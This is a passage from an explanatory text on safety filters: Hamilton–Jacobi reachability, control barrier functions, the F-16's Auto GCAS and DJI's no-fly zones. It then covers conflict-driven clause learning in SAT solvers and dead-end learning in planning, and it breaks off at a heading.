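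Computation grows only moderately with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines that can each be idle, working or broken have 59,049 joint states, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. Limited sensors also make the problem harder. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that the problem is easy to solve when the supervisor observes the system perfectly but intractable in general when its observations are imperfect.

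### Stopping distance

Momentum has much the same effect as the door that never closes. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If its planner bans only the obstacle and the car starts braking 10 m away, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. As with LaValle's particle, the ban has to cover the whole stopping distance.

An engineer who is unsure of the brakes might cautiously assume a deceleration of 4 m/s². The stopping distance becomes 50 m, so the planner gives up another 10 m of usable distance at this speed. This margin protects the car if the brakes are slightly worn. But on a wet road where the car can manage only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop, so even the cautious estimate misses some failures.

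### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The formula for stopping distance works because the car moves in a straight line and braking is always the best response. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a general method for finding the doomed states of a system with more complicated motion. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give its central equation, which with slightly different letters is:

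V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

- *x* is the current state, such as the car's distance from a wall and its speed.
- *u* is an action, such as braking.
- *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows if the system takes action *u* in state *x*.
- *l*(*x*) is a safety margin chosen by the designer. It is negative inside the failure set and is often the distance to that set.
- *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it always takes the best action for safety.

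If V is below zero, the state is either already a failure or an unavoidable-failure state, from which the system will enter the failure set whatever it does. If V is zero or more, at least one course of action keeps the system out of failure.

In a simple example, a toy car approaches a wall. Each second it moves forward at its current speed and can then change that speed by up to 1 m/s. The margin *l* is the distance to the wall, and it becomes negative if the car goes past the wall. At 3 m/s, the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 m to stop.

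| Distance | Speed | l | V | V if the car may slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 3 m/s | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 m | 3 m/s | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 m | 3 m/s | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A computer can find V without knowing the stopping distance. It sets V equal to *l* everywhere, then applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the car at 5 m and 3 m/s, the value falls from 5 to 2, then to 0 and finally to −1. Each pass covers one more second of motion, and the −1 after the third pass means the car will overshoot by a metre.

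The last column allows for a *disturbance*, an influence that the controller cannot choose. Here the road may carry the car an extra metre in any second when it is moving. To handle this, the equation takes the worst disturbance *d* for each action:

V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d))}

The safe distance at 3 m/s rises from 6 m to 9 m because the car may slip in each of the three seconds it takes to stop. If the road turns out to be dry, the extra 3 m was unnecessary. Supervisory control also assumes the worst case, excluding any position from which the cat could reach the mouse, even if the cat would not go there.

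The doomed region can also depend on the direction of travel. One of Nakamura and colleagues' test cases is a simulated vehicle that always moves at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. When it heads straight for the centre of the obstacle, it must start turning by the time it is about half a metre from the edge. When it drives directly away, it is safe even right beside the edge.

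### Safety filters

Once a computer has calculated V, an engineer can use it in a safety filter. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues describe leaves proposed actions alone while V is above zero, and switches to the safest available action when the system is on the verge of being doomed. Because it can override any proposal, the same filter can work with a well-trained controller, a poor one or a human operator.

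A filter that checks only the current state can switch too late. At 7 m and 3 m/s, V for the toy car on a dry road is 1, so such a filter would let the car keep its speed. One second later the car is 4 m from the wall, still at 3 m/s, and V is −2. The filter should therefore check the state that the proposed action leads to, or switch before V gets close to zero.

The main obstacle to computing V is the number of states. The turning vehicle's state has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading, so a grid with 100 points along each dimension has a million points. A robot arm with seven joints needs 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, and such a grid would have 10²⁸ points. Later researchers avoided the grid by training neural networks to approximate V, in some cases inside a learned model of the world. Others built filters called shields around agents that learn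 by trial and error.

The designer also has to supply *l*. This is simple for collisions, where *l* can be a distance, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that it is much harder for failures such as spilling a liquid.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids computing V. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or more in the states the system may occupy, and the filter allows only actions that satisfy

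dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with *h* above zero and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

For the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², a suitable *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, or *d* − *v*²/10. Working out dh/dt shows that the car must brake at 5 × (1 − α*h*/*v*) m/s² or more. If α is 0.5 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the filter starts to require braking 80 m from the obstacle. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 60 m away, *h* is 20 m and the required braking is 2.5 m/s². Full braking becomes necessary only when *h* reaches zero.

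A reachability filter would do nothing until 40 m and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function gives a smoother ride, but it restricts the driver earlier, while the car could still stop comfortably. Raising α to 2 moves the start of braking from 80 m to 50 m, closer to the reachability filter's 40 m.

The barrier approach keeps the guarantee that the system will not enter the failure set, provided that *h* is valid and the model is right. It only has to check one inequality at each moment, without a grid, so it can work for systems with many dimensions. However, someone has to find a valid *h*, one for which some available action always satisfies the condition. The region where *h* is zero or more may also be much smaller than the region where V is zero or more. For example, if the designer of the car's barrier assumes braking of 4 m/s², the car loses the same 10 m as before.

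A natural choice of *h* can be invalid. If *h* is the distance to the obstacle, dh/dt is minus the speed, which the brakes cannot change instantly. With α equal to 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s just satisfies the condition at a distance of 20 m. A moment later, no amount of braking can satisfy it, and the car crashes because it needs 40 m to stop. *Exponential* control barrier functions deal with this by adding a condition on how fast dh/dt changes, which the brakes affect immediately.

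### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a safety filter that may override the controller, in this case the pilot, to prevent these crashes.

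Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, list its three main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their missions.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Higher requirements override lower ones, so the system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission. The FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a system that cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors. It inhibits itself because a recovery based on the wrong orientation could pull the aircraft into the ground.

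The collision avoidance system ranks collision prevention last because of problems with earlier systems, which only warned the pilot. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react. In a dive that loses 150 m every second, allowing two seconds for a reaction means sounding the alarm 300 m higher. Griffin and colleagues report that such systems often gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots learned to ignore them, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all. Extra training did not prevent the accidents either. An automatic system does not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

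Auto GCAS repeatedly makes the following check:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g.
2. It scans a digital terrain map in a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. The fan bends into a turn, and in a steep dive the system scans an octagon instead, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
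3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground ahead.
4. If the predicted path touches the profile, it takes control and carries out the recovery, known as a "fly-up".

This takes far less computation than Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, because the system checks one recovery manoeuvre instead of searching all possible actions for the best one. As a result, it may intervene when another escape, such as a turn into a side valley, is still available. Keeping only the highest point in each strip is also cautious, since the aircraft might pass beside that point instead of over it.

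The method took about 25 years to develop. In the mid-1980s, an early version on a test aircraft used a radar altimeter, which measured only the height of the ground directly below and so could not detect a hillside ahead. Engineers switched to digital terrain maps in 1992 and demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive until upgrades to the fleet between 2000 and 2005. The Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

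Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to help with the recovery. In December 2026, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s (*Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These figures come from the manufacturer, which does not give a count of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

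Figures for unwanted activations are scarcer. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a pilot who recalled three nuisance fly-ups in about 1,000 hours of flying by one squadron. This would be roughly one per aircraft per year if an F-16 flies 300 hours a year, as Griffin and colleagues assume, but one pilot's recollection is weak evidence for a whole fleet. The same pilot said that early users often complained about fly-ups during strafing, when an aircraft dives towards a ground target to fire its gun. The pilot thought this happened when the approach was too slow and shallow or too fast and steep, and that a correctly flown attack did not trigger the system.

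Engineers tried to reduce both kinds of error at once. Edwards Air Force Base reported that changes since 2010 to the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvres and height margins had widened the protection while making nuisance activations less likely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes how the developers used a pilot-activated recovery system to help determine what counts as a nuisance. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that research still pays too little attention to the problem. Their design uses exponential control barrier functions that adapt to the main flight parameters.

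Pilots can override Auto GCAS, so it also depends on their trust. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that F-16 pilots generally received it well, and that the lives it had saved helped to build trust. It also found that a display cue showing when a fly-up was approaching could change how pilots flew. The US Navy also plans to install the system on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

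### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, built a map of forbidden airspace into its products in 2013. The system, called GEO, used satellite positioning to keep drones out of places such as airports and prisons. DJI did this voluntarily and extended the map after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. A simple ban did not suit every user, since an airline, for instance, might want to fly drones for its own purposes (Fortune, 2015).

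DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". The flight app now warns operators that they are near restricted airspace but lets them decide whether to proceed. Operators still legally need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In a second statement that month, DJI defended the decision on several grounds:

- Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. They had instead introduced measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate.
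- The ban blocked legal flights. An operator could get instant approval through the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for DJI to review an unlocking request by hand. DJI said such delays were unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.
- The map was partly wrong. DJI had drawn the zones around airports from an international standard, which did not always match the FAA's own data.
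- Similar changes in Europe during 2024 had produced "no evidence of increased risk".

The complaint about delays concerns lost solutions, since the map excluded permitted flights. A mismatched map can cause both kinds of error, blocking legal airspace and leaving restricted airspace open. But replacing the map with FAA data would have addressed the mismatch without removing the ban, and faster unlocking would have reduced the delays. Only the argument that operators should be responsible favours warnings over a more accurate ban.

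Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that he expected the greatest effect among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. These pilots may not realise they are doing anything wrong, so geofencing can stop them when the threat of a penalty would not. Neither DJI's statement nor the posts by Schulman that Engadget quotes include figures, so they do not show how many dangerous flights geofencing prevented.

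Engadget also pointed out that operators can turn off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams. The week before the change, a DJI drone in this weight class damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and temporarily put it out of service. The FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. The collision suggests that enforcing the rules after a violation is harder with small drones, but it doesn't prove that removing the ban was dangerous, because DJI's geofencing was still in place at the time.

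In November 2025, DJI (2025) extended the change to all its remaining markets and said it would close the unlocking service early in 2026.

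## Learning from contradictions in logic solvers, from 1996

DJI's map blocked some legal flights partly because it did not match the aviation authority's data. Programs that solve logic problems avoid this kind of error by deriving every exclusion from the problem itself. When such a program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. The rule provably removes no valid solution.

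These programs solve the *satisfiability problem*, or SAT, which is to determine whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik) lists planning, cryptography, software package dependencies and the checking of hardware and software designs among the applications. *GRASP* (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996) describes the first solver to use conflict-driven clause learning. Bayardo and Schrag (1997) developed a similar method in *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*.

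### Clauses and unit propagation

A solver usually receives the formula as a list of *clauses*. A clause is a set of *literals* joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the clause (¬a ∨ b) means that a is false or b is true, so if a is true, b must be true. A solution makes at least one literal true in every clause.

If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true. Solvers apply this rule repeatedly, because each forced value may force others. This process is called *unit propagation*.

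The basic search procedure, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after its inventors, Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver makes a *decision* by guessing a value for one variable, then propagates the consequences before making the next decision. Each decision starts a new *level*. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a *conflict*, and it backtracks chronologically to the latest decision that still has an untried value.

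### A conflict, step by step

Suppose a formula includes these three clauses:

1. (¬a ∨ b)
2. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
3. (¬c ∨ ¬d)

The solver also has to choose a value for x, which appears in none of them. It makes three decisions:

| Level | Decision | Forced values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is true | b is true (clause 1) |
| 2 | x is true | None |
| 3 | c is true | d is true (clause 2) and d is false (clause 3) |

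*Conflict analysis* starts from the two clauses that conflict over d. Clause 2 requires d to be true if b and c are true, while clause 3 requires d to be false if c is true. So b and c cannot both be true, and the solver adds the *learned clause* (¬b ∨ ¬c). This is the nogood {b, c} in another notation, much like the records that Stallman and Sussman's circuit program kept in the 1970s.

Because b has been true since level 1, the learned clause would have forced c to be false at that level if it had been present then. The solver therefore undoes levels 3 and 2 and sets c to false at level 1. Skipping levels in this way is called *backjumping*.

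A DPLL solver would also set c to false, but it would keep x and record nothing. If it later changed x and tried c again, it would run into the same conflict. With 20 irrelevant decisions in place of x, it could run into that conflict more than a million times.

The five variables have 32 possible assignments, and 14 of them satisfy the three clauses. The learned clause excludes the eight assignments in which b and c are both true. None of those eight satisfies the three clauses, but the solver can now avoid them sooner, because making b true immediately forces c to be false. Before the conflict, it forced nothing else.

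Most later solvers jump back after the first conflict, as in the worked example. GRASP first tried the opposite value of the latest decision, and jumped only if this produced a second conflict that did not depend on the current level. Marques-Silva and Sakallah give an example in the 1999 journal version of the paper, in which a conflict occurs at level 6. Reversing the decision there leads to another conflict, whose causes all come from levels 1 to 3, so GRASP returns straight to level 3.

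### Why learned clauses are sound

The step that combined clauses 2 and 3 is called *resolution*. From (A ∨ y) and (B ∨ ¬y), it derives (A ∨ B), where A and B stand for the other literals in each clause. Any solution must satisfy both original clauses. If y is false, a literal in A must be true, and if y is true, a literal in B must be true. Either way, the solution satisfies (A ∨ B).

Analysing a conflict often takes many resolution steps, some of which may use clauses that the solver learned earlier. The first learned clause follows from the original clauses alone, so every solution satisfies it. The second follows from the original clauses and the first learned clause, so every solution satisfies it too, and the same argument covers each later clause. Learned clauses therefore never exclude a solution, however many the solver adds.

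The proof does not use the solver's decisions. In the example, (¬b ∨ ¬c) follows from clauses 2 and 3, so it remains valid even if the solver later sets a to false. Like any nogood, though, it can be wrong if the rules it came from are wrong.

### Choosing which clause to learn

A clause with *k* literals excludes one in every 2ᵏ assignments, so shorter clauses exclude more, as de Kleer's smaller nogoods did. They also take effect earlier in the search, because fewer of their literals have to become false before they force a value.

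One conflict can yield several clauses. In the worked example, the solver could trace b back to the decision that caused it and learn (¬a ∨ ¬c). This clause is also sound and just as short, but less useful. Clause 1 and (¬b ∨ ¬c) together imply it, but clause 1 and (¬a ∨ ¬c) do not imply (¬b ∨ ¬c), because (¬a ∨ ¬c) doesn't rule out c when b is true and a is false.

GRASP looked for shorter clauses by finding *unique implication points*, which are values at the current level that every chain of deductions from the latest decision to the conflict passes through. In Marques-Silva and Sakallah's example, simple analysis yields (¬x₁ ∨ x₉ ∨ x₁₀ ∨ x₁₁), which excludes a sixteenth of all assignments. Every chain passes through x₄, so GRASP can instead learn two clauses, (¬x₁ ∨ x₉ ∨ x₄) and (¬x₄ ∨ x₁₀ ∨ x₁₁). Each excludes an eighth of all assignments, and the two eighths don't overlap because x₄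 is false in the first and true in the second, so together the clauses exclude a quarter.

### Making the clauses cheap to check

Like PRODIGY's rules, learned clauses take time to check. Marques-Silva and Sakallah measured the effect on formulas for detecting faults in circuits. They set a maximum size for the clauses GRASP could keep, and raised it in steps from 0 to 100 literals. The number of backtracks kept falling as the limit rose. Running time fell until the limit reached about 30 literals, then rose.

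GRASP solved all of these circuit formulas within its limit of 10,000 seconds, while all but one of the other solvers failed to finish many of them. The results on a more varied set of benchmarks were mixed. POSIT, which had no clause learning, was faster on five classes of problem. GRASP usually did a similar amount of search on those problems, so its analysis of conflicts mostly added time without reducing the search.

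In 2001, *Chaff*, by Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, sped up unit propagation, which they found typically took more than 90% of a solver's time. Chaff watches just two literals in each clause, neither of them false, whereas the obvious method updates a counter whenever any literal in the clause becomes false. While neither watched literal is false, the clause cannot force anything, so the solver can ignore it even if, for example, its 18 other literals become false. When a watched literal does become false, Chaff looks for a replacement in the same clause. If there is none, the other watched literal has to be true. The solver doesn't need to update anything in the clauses when it backtracks.

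Chaff also uses learned clauses to choose its decisions. Each literal has a counter that goes up whenever the literal appears in a new learned clause, and Chaff picks the unassigned literal with the highest count. It periodically divides all the counts by a constant, so recent conflicts matter most. It also uses *restarts*, which clear every decision but keep the learned clauses still in storage. On difficult problems, Chaff was ten to a hundred times faster than earlier solvers. It solved all nine problems in one set from microprocessor verification, while GRASP and another solver, SATO, each solved two.

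### What happens without learning

These comparisons involve whole solvers that differ in many ways. Bayardo and Schrag isolated the effect of learning by running versions of a single solver, 100 times each, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The table gives the share of runs that failed on three problems and, in brackets, the average time of the successful runs:

| Version | Bridge fault in a circuit | Stuck-at fault in a circuit | Tower of Hanoi |
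|---|---|---|---|
| No backjumping or learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backjumping only | 0% (115 s) | 23% (415 s) | 94% (325 s) |
| Also keeps clauses of up to four literals | 0% (0.5 s) | 4% (278 s) | 79% (227 s) |
| Also keeps clauses by relevance | 0% (0.6 s) | 0% (46 s) | 1% (183 s) |

The version in the last row keeps a clause of any length until more than four of its variables have changed since the solver derived it. It did much better than the size limit on the two harder problems, so a long clause can be worth keeping if it is about the part of the search space that the solver is exploring.

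Bayardo and Schrag report that learning gave little advantage on randomly generated formulas, where short nogoods exist but seem to take long chains of reasoning to derive. Every version of their solver also failed on two of the circuit-design problems, which were trivial for WSAT, a program that changes one variable at a time with some randomness. However, WSAT can't prove that a problem has no solution, while the learning solver proved this for one planning problem in about three minutes.

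Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, ran a larger test. They took 1,000 formulas from 12 application areas, the largest with more than two million variables, and shuffled each in ten ways. They then ran the solver MiniSAT on all 10,000 versions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and switched off one feature at a time:

| Feature switched off | Runs solved |
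|---|---|
| None | 9,068 |
| Restarts | 8,653 |
| Watched literals | 8,409 |
| Choosing decisions from recent conflicts | 6,932 |
| Clause learning and backjumping | 4,837 |

The effect varied greatly between areas. Turning off learning reduced the number of runs MiniSAT solved from 1,000 to 965 out of 1,000 on generating tests for circuits, and from 87 to 0 out of 100 on network configuration. The totals somewhat overstate the contribution of learning, because turning it off also disabled backjumping. The version without learning also kept analysing conflicts, because it needed the analysis to make decisions, and then discarded the results.

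MiniSAT normally removes redundant literals from each learned clause. When Katebi and colleagues turned this off, it solved 8,997 runs instead of 9,068. So shortening the clauses mattered far less than learning them.

A solver could also derive extra clauses without first reaching a conflict, for example through "recursive learning", which looks for consequences that simple propagation misses. *An Experimental Study of Satisfiability Search Heuristics*, by Sakallah, Aloul and Marques-Silva, compared these clauses with those learned from conflicts and found that the ones from conflicts generally saved more time.

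### Why remembering shortens proofs

A solver's run on a formula with no solution amounts to a proof that none exists. Such a proof can consist of resolution steps that end in the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can never be true. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2004) used the length of these proofs to measure what clause learning adds.

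A DPLL run corresponds to a *tree-like* proof, which must derive a clause again each time it is reused. *General resolution* can derive a clause once and reuse it freely. Suppose a proof has a chain of 30 intermediate results, and each is used twice to obtain the next. General resolution derives each result once, but a tree-like proof with the same structure derives the first one more than a billion times. For some families of formulas, even the shortest tree-like proofs are exponentially longer than the shortest general ones.

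A learned clause is a stored intermediate result that a solver can reuse any number of times. Beame and colleagues proved that clause learning can produce exponentially shorter proofs than tree-like resolution, and that a slight variant with unlimited restarts is as powerful as general resolution.

This result shows that a short run exists, but a solver may not find it. Beame and colleagues note that with a bad order of decisions, a learning solver can be as slow as one without learning. They derived better orders from the structure of the original problem and obtained exponential speedups on formulas that resemble the scheduling of dependent tasks.

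Recent research has brought the theory closer to real solvers, which cannot guess the ideal decision every time. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh, in Ignatiev and Szeider's *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, studied formulas stating that a finite ordered list has no smallest element. Tree-like proofs that this is impossible are exponentially long, but the researchers proved that a solver with a fixed decision rule similar to Chaff's needs only polynomial time.

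A solver that learns by resolution shares resolution's limits. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Counting makes this obvious, but resolution has no concise way to count.

Two other papers in Ignatiev and Szeider's volume describe ways around such limits. Beame and Sun extended clause learning to statements about whether a sum is odd or even, and their solver beat leading programs on a selection of problems of that type. Pollitt and colleagues introduced new variables, each of which can replace a group of literals that recurs in learned clauses. This helped substantially on hard combinatorial problems without slowing the solver on competition benchmarks.

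### Why solvers delete most of what they learn

A solver that meets 5,000 conflicts per second learns 18 million clauses in an hour. Even with watched literals, so many clauses slow propagation, and most concern parts of the search space that the solver may never revisit. Solvers therefore delete most learned clauses during the search.

The early solvers used simple criteria for deleting learned clauses. GRASP kept a clause over its size limit only while the clause was forcing a value. Chaff deleted a clause when more than a set number of its literals, typically 100 to 200, became unassigned.

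Glucose, a solver that Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon introduced in 2009, gives each learned clause a quality score instead. The score is the number of different decision levels among the clause's literals when the solver learns it, and lower is better. A clause with six literals, three from level 4 and three from level 9, scores 2, while a clause with three literals from levels 2, 5 and 9 scores 3. The clause (¬b ∨ ¬c) in the worked example scores 2, because b comes from level 1 and c from level 3.

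The idea is that values from the same level tend to recur together because they followed from the same decision. The six-literal clause may therefore need only one or two decisions before it forces a value again, while the shorter clause may need more. Glucose periodically sorts its learned clauses and deletes the worse half, but it always keeps those that score 2. The score only predicts how useful a clause will be, so Glucose sometimes deletes clauses it later has to relearn.

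Deleting learned clauses can't produce a wrong answer. The original clauses stay, and any solution the solver reports has to satisfy all of them. If the solver reports no solution, it has derived the empty clause through valid steps, and deleting a clause doesn't invalidate the steps that used it. In the worked example, a solver that deleted (¬b ∨ ¬c) might try b and c together again, but it would only reach the same conflict and relearn the clause.

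A solver that restarts often and also deletes clauses could still run forever, because each restart clears all the decisions and the solver may repeat the same work. Moskewicz and colleagues point out that this threatens completeness. To address it, they slowly relax the deletion rule so that the solver keeps more clauses the longer it runs. They also lengthened the interval between restarts.

### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

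Conflict-driven clause learning is still the basis of the leading solvers. One of them, Kissat, won all three categories of the SAT Competition's main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. In 2025 the competition had 400 problems in its main track, with 26 sequential and eight parallel solvers. MallobSat was the best parallel solver, its developers report in SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

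SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) gives the winners of the three tracks in July 2026:

| Track | Winner | Time limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential) | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 200 s | 301 |

Mallob runs many solvers at once and lets them share learned clauses, which works because a clause that one solver derives from a formula is valid for every other solver working on that formula. The extra hardware in the cloud track mainly saved time. That track allowed five times as many core-seconds per problem as the parallel track, and its winner solved one more problem. Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track.

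Both winning programs first ran Satsuma, which excludes options by *symmetry breaking* instead of clause learning. If a factory has two identical machines, swapping their jobs turns any valid schedule into another valid one. Symmetry breaking adds a rule, such as giving the longest job to machine 1, so that the solver considers only one schedule of each pair. The rule removes valid solutions, so it is not a sound exclusion, but it leaves at least one if any exist. The search therefore remains complete, although a user who wants every schedule has to restore the missing ones.

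Anders, Codel and Heule describe the latest version in Ignatiev and Szeider's volume. Older methods often made the formula much larger. Their method adds only clauses with one or two literals, which let the solver simplify the formula and may reveal further symmetries. It improved the competition score of another solver, CaDiCaL, by 22% on the 2025 benchmarks. This score combines running time with a penalty for unsolved problems.

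Backjumping can erase values that had nothing to do with the conflict, as it did with x in the worked example. Many solvers reduce the wasted work by remembering the erased value and trying it first next time. In tests by Katebi and colleagues, MiniSAT solved 9,068 runs with this feature on and 8,918 with it off. In a recent paper, also in Ignatiev and Szeider's volume, Coutelier, Hader and Kovács trace which values depend on the conflict so that the solver can undo fewer of them. Their experimental solver needed fewer propagation steps and ran faster with this method than with the standard ones.

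The soundness proof covers the method, but a program that implements it can still contain bugs. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* therefore requires main-track solvers to supply certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. The solution itself is enough for a satisfiable formula, but *Output Format* requires a proof for an unsatisfiable one, which a separate, formally verified program checks.

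A checker can often test a learned clause by assuming that all its literals are false and applying unit propagation. For (¬b ∨ ¬c), it makes b and c true, and clauses 2 and 3 then contradict each other, so the learned clause must hold. Symmetry-breaking clauses generally fail this test because they remove real solutions. They need a checker that can verify that at least one solution remains.

Checking becomes harder when hundreds of solvers exchange clauses. SAtRes also entered a version of Mallob that checked its proofs as it ran. That version performed significantly worse than the winning one, perhaps partly because it used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, in Ignatiev and Szeider's volume, had each solver write its own proof file and checked the files in parallel. In tests on up to 3,072 cores, recording the proofs added little to the solving time.

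## Learning dead ends in automated planning, from 2010

Clause learning works on a formula with a fixed set of variables, but nobody knows in advance how many steps a plan will need. A program can still use a SAT solver for planning by choosing a length, such as 10 steps, and giving each step its own copy of the variables. If the solver proves that no 10-step plan exists, the program tries 11 steps.

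Some clauses that are valid with a limit of 10 steps are false with a limit of 11. Suppose a truck needs six moves to get from a depot to its destination. With a limit of 10, the solver can learn that the truck must not be at the depot after step 5, because only five moves remain. With a limit of 11, six moves remain, so the old clause would exclude a working plan.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn* (2017), note that most earlier work on learning nogoods while searching through states assumed a limit on the plan's length. No plan of any length reaches the goal from a dead end, so a program that proves a state is a dead end can exclude it permanently. It is hard to find a proof that takes less work than exploring every state reachable from the dead end.

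### SixthSense: guessing a nogood and then checking it

*SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) describes a program that learns dead ends in planning problems where actions have random results. A planner can easily spot a dead end where no action is available, but it takes much longer to recognise one where the agent can keep acting without ever succeeding. Such dead ends often share a simple cause. A Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot reach its goal, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point, so the single nogood "upside down" can cover millions of states.

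SixthSense finds nogoods in four steps:

1. It collects about 100 conditions for success. To get them, it takes plans that work and reasons backwards from the goal to the facts each plan needs. A state that meets one of these conditions has some chance of reaching the goal, so it is not a dead end.
2. It builds a candidate nogood that contradicts every condition in the collection, favouring facts that were common in the dead ends the planner has already met.
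3. It checks whether the candidate really rules out success.
4. If the candidate passes, the program tries removing each fact in turn, and leaves it out if the shorter nogood also passes.

One of the test problems involves stacking blocks that may explode, after which the robot arm cannot move them. Suppose block 4 has to end up on block 8. In simplified form, there are three alternative conditions for success: block 4 is already on block 8; the arm is holding block 4 and block 8 is intact; or both blocks are intact and the arm is free. The candidate "block 4 is not on block 8, and block 8 has exploded" contradicts all three, so it is a true nogood. If the collection lacked the last condition, the program might propose "block 4 is not on block 8, and the arm is not holding block 4". The program needs the check in step 3 because this candidate would be wrong, as the arm could still pick up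 block 4.

An exact check is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. SixthSense uses an easier test that treats every fact the candidate does not mention as both true and false, so these facts never block an action. The test also considers only conflicts between pairs of facts or pairs of actions. If the goal is unreachable even under these assumptions, no state the candidate covers can reach it. The nogoods that pass are therefore sound, although the test may reject some valid ones.

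The program first tries to learn after the planner has found 10 dead ends. It halves the number of new dead ends needed for the next attempt after a success and doubles it after a failure. Kolobov and colleagues capped the batch at 10,000 because they found that very large batches mixed dead ends with different causes, which made success less likely.

In a driving problem from a planning competition, the agent must reach its destination alive, but the rules let the car keep driving after the agent has died. One nogood, "not alive", covers all the hidden dead ends, and SixthSense always found it from the first 10 examples. The exploding blocks problem needed up to a few dozen nogoods. On large problems, SixthSense typically cut planning time by 30–50% and memory use by up to 90%, which let one planner solve problems that had exceeded its 2 GB memory limit. On small problems, it sometimes made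 planning slightly slower.

Unlike PRODIGY, SixthSense could not learn general statements about blocks. A misplaced block underneath an exploded one is stuck, but SixthSense would need a separate nogood for each arrangement of named blocks. Each nogood covers so few dead ends that the program is unlikely to find it.

### Traps

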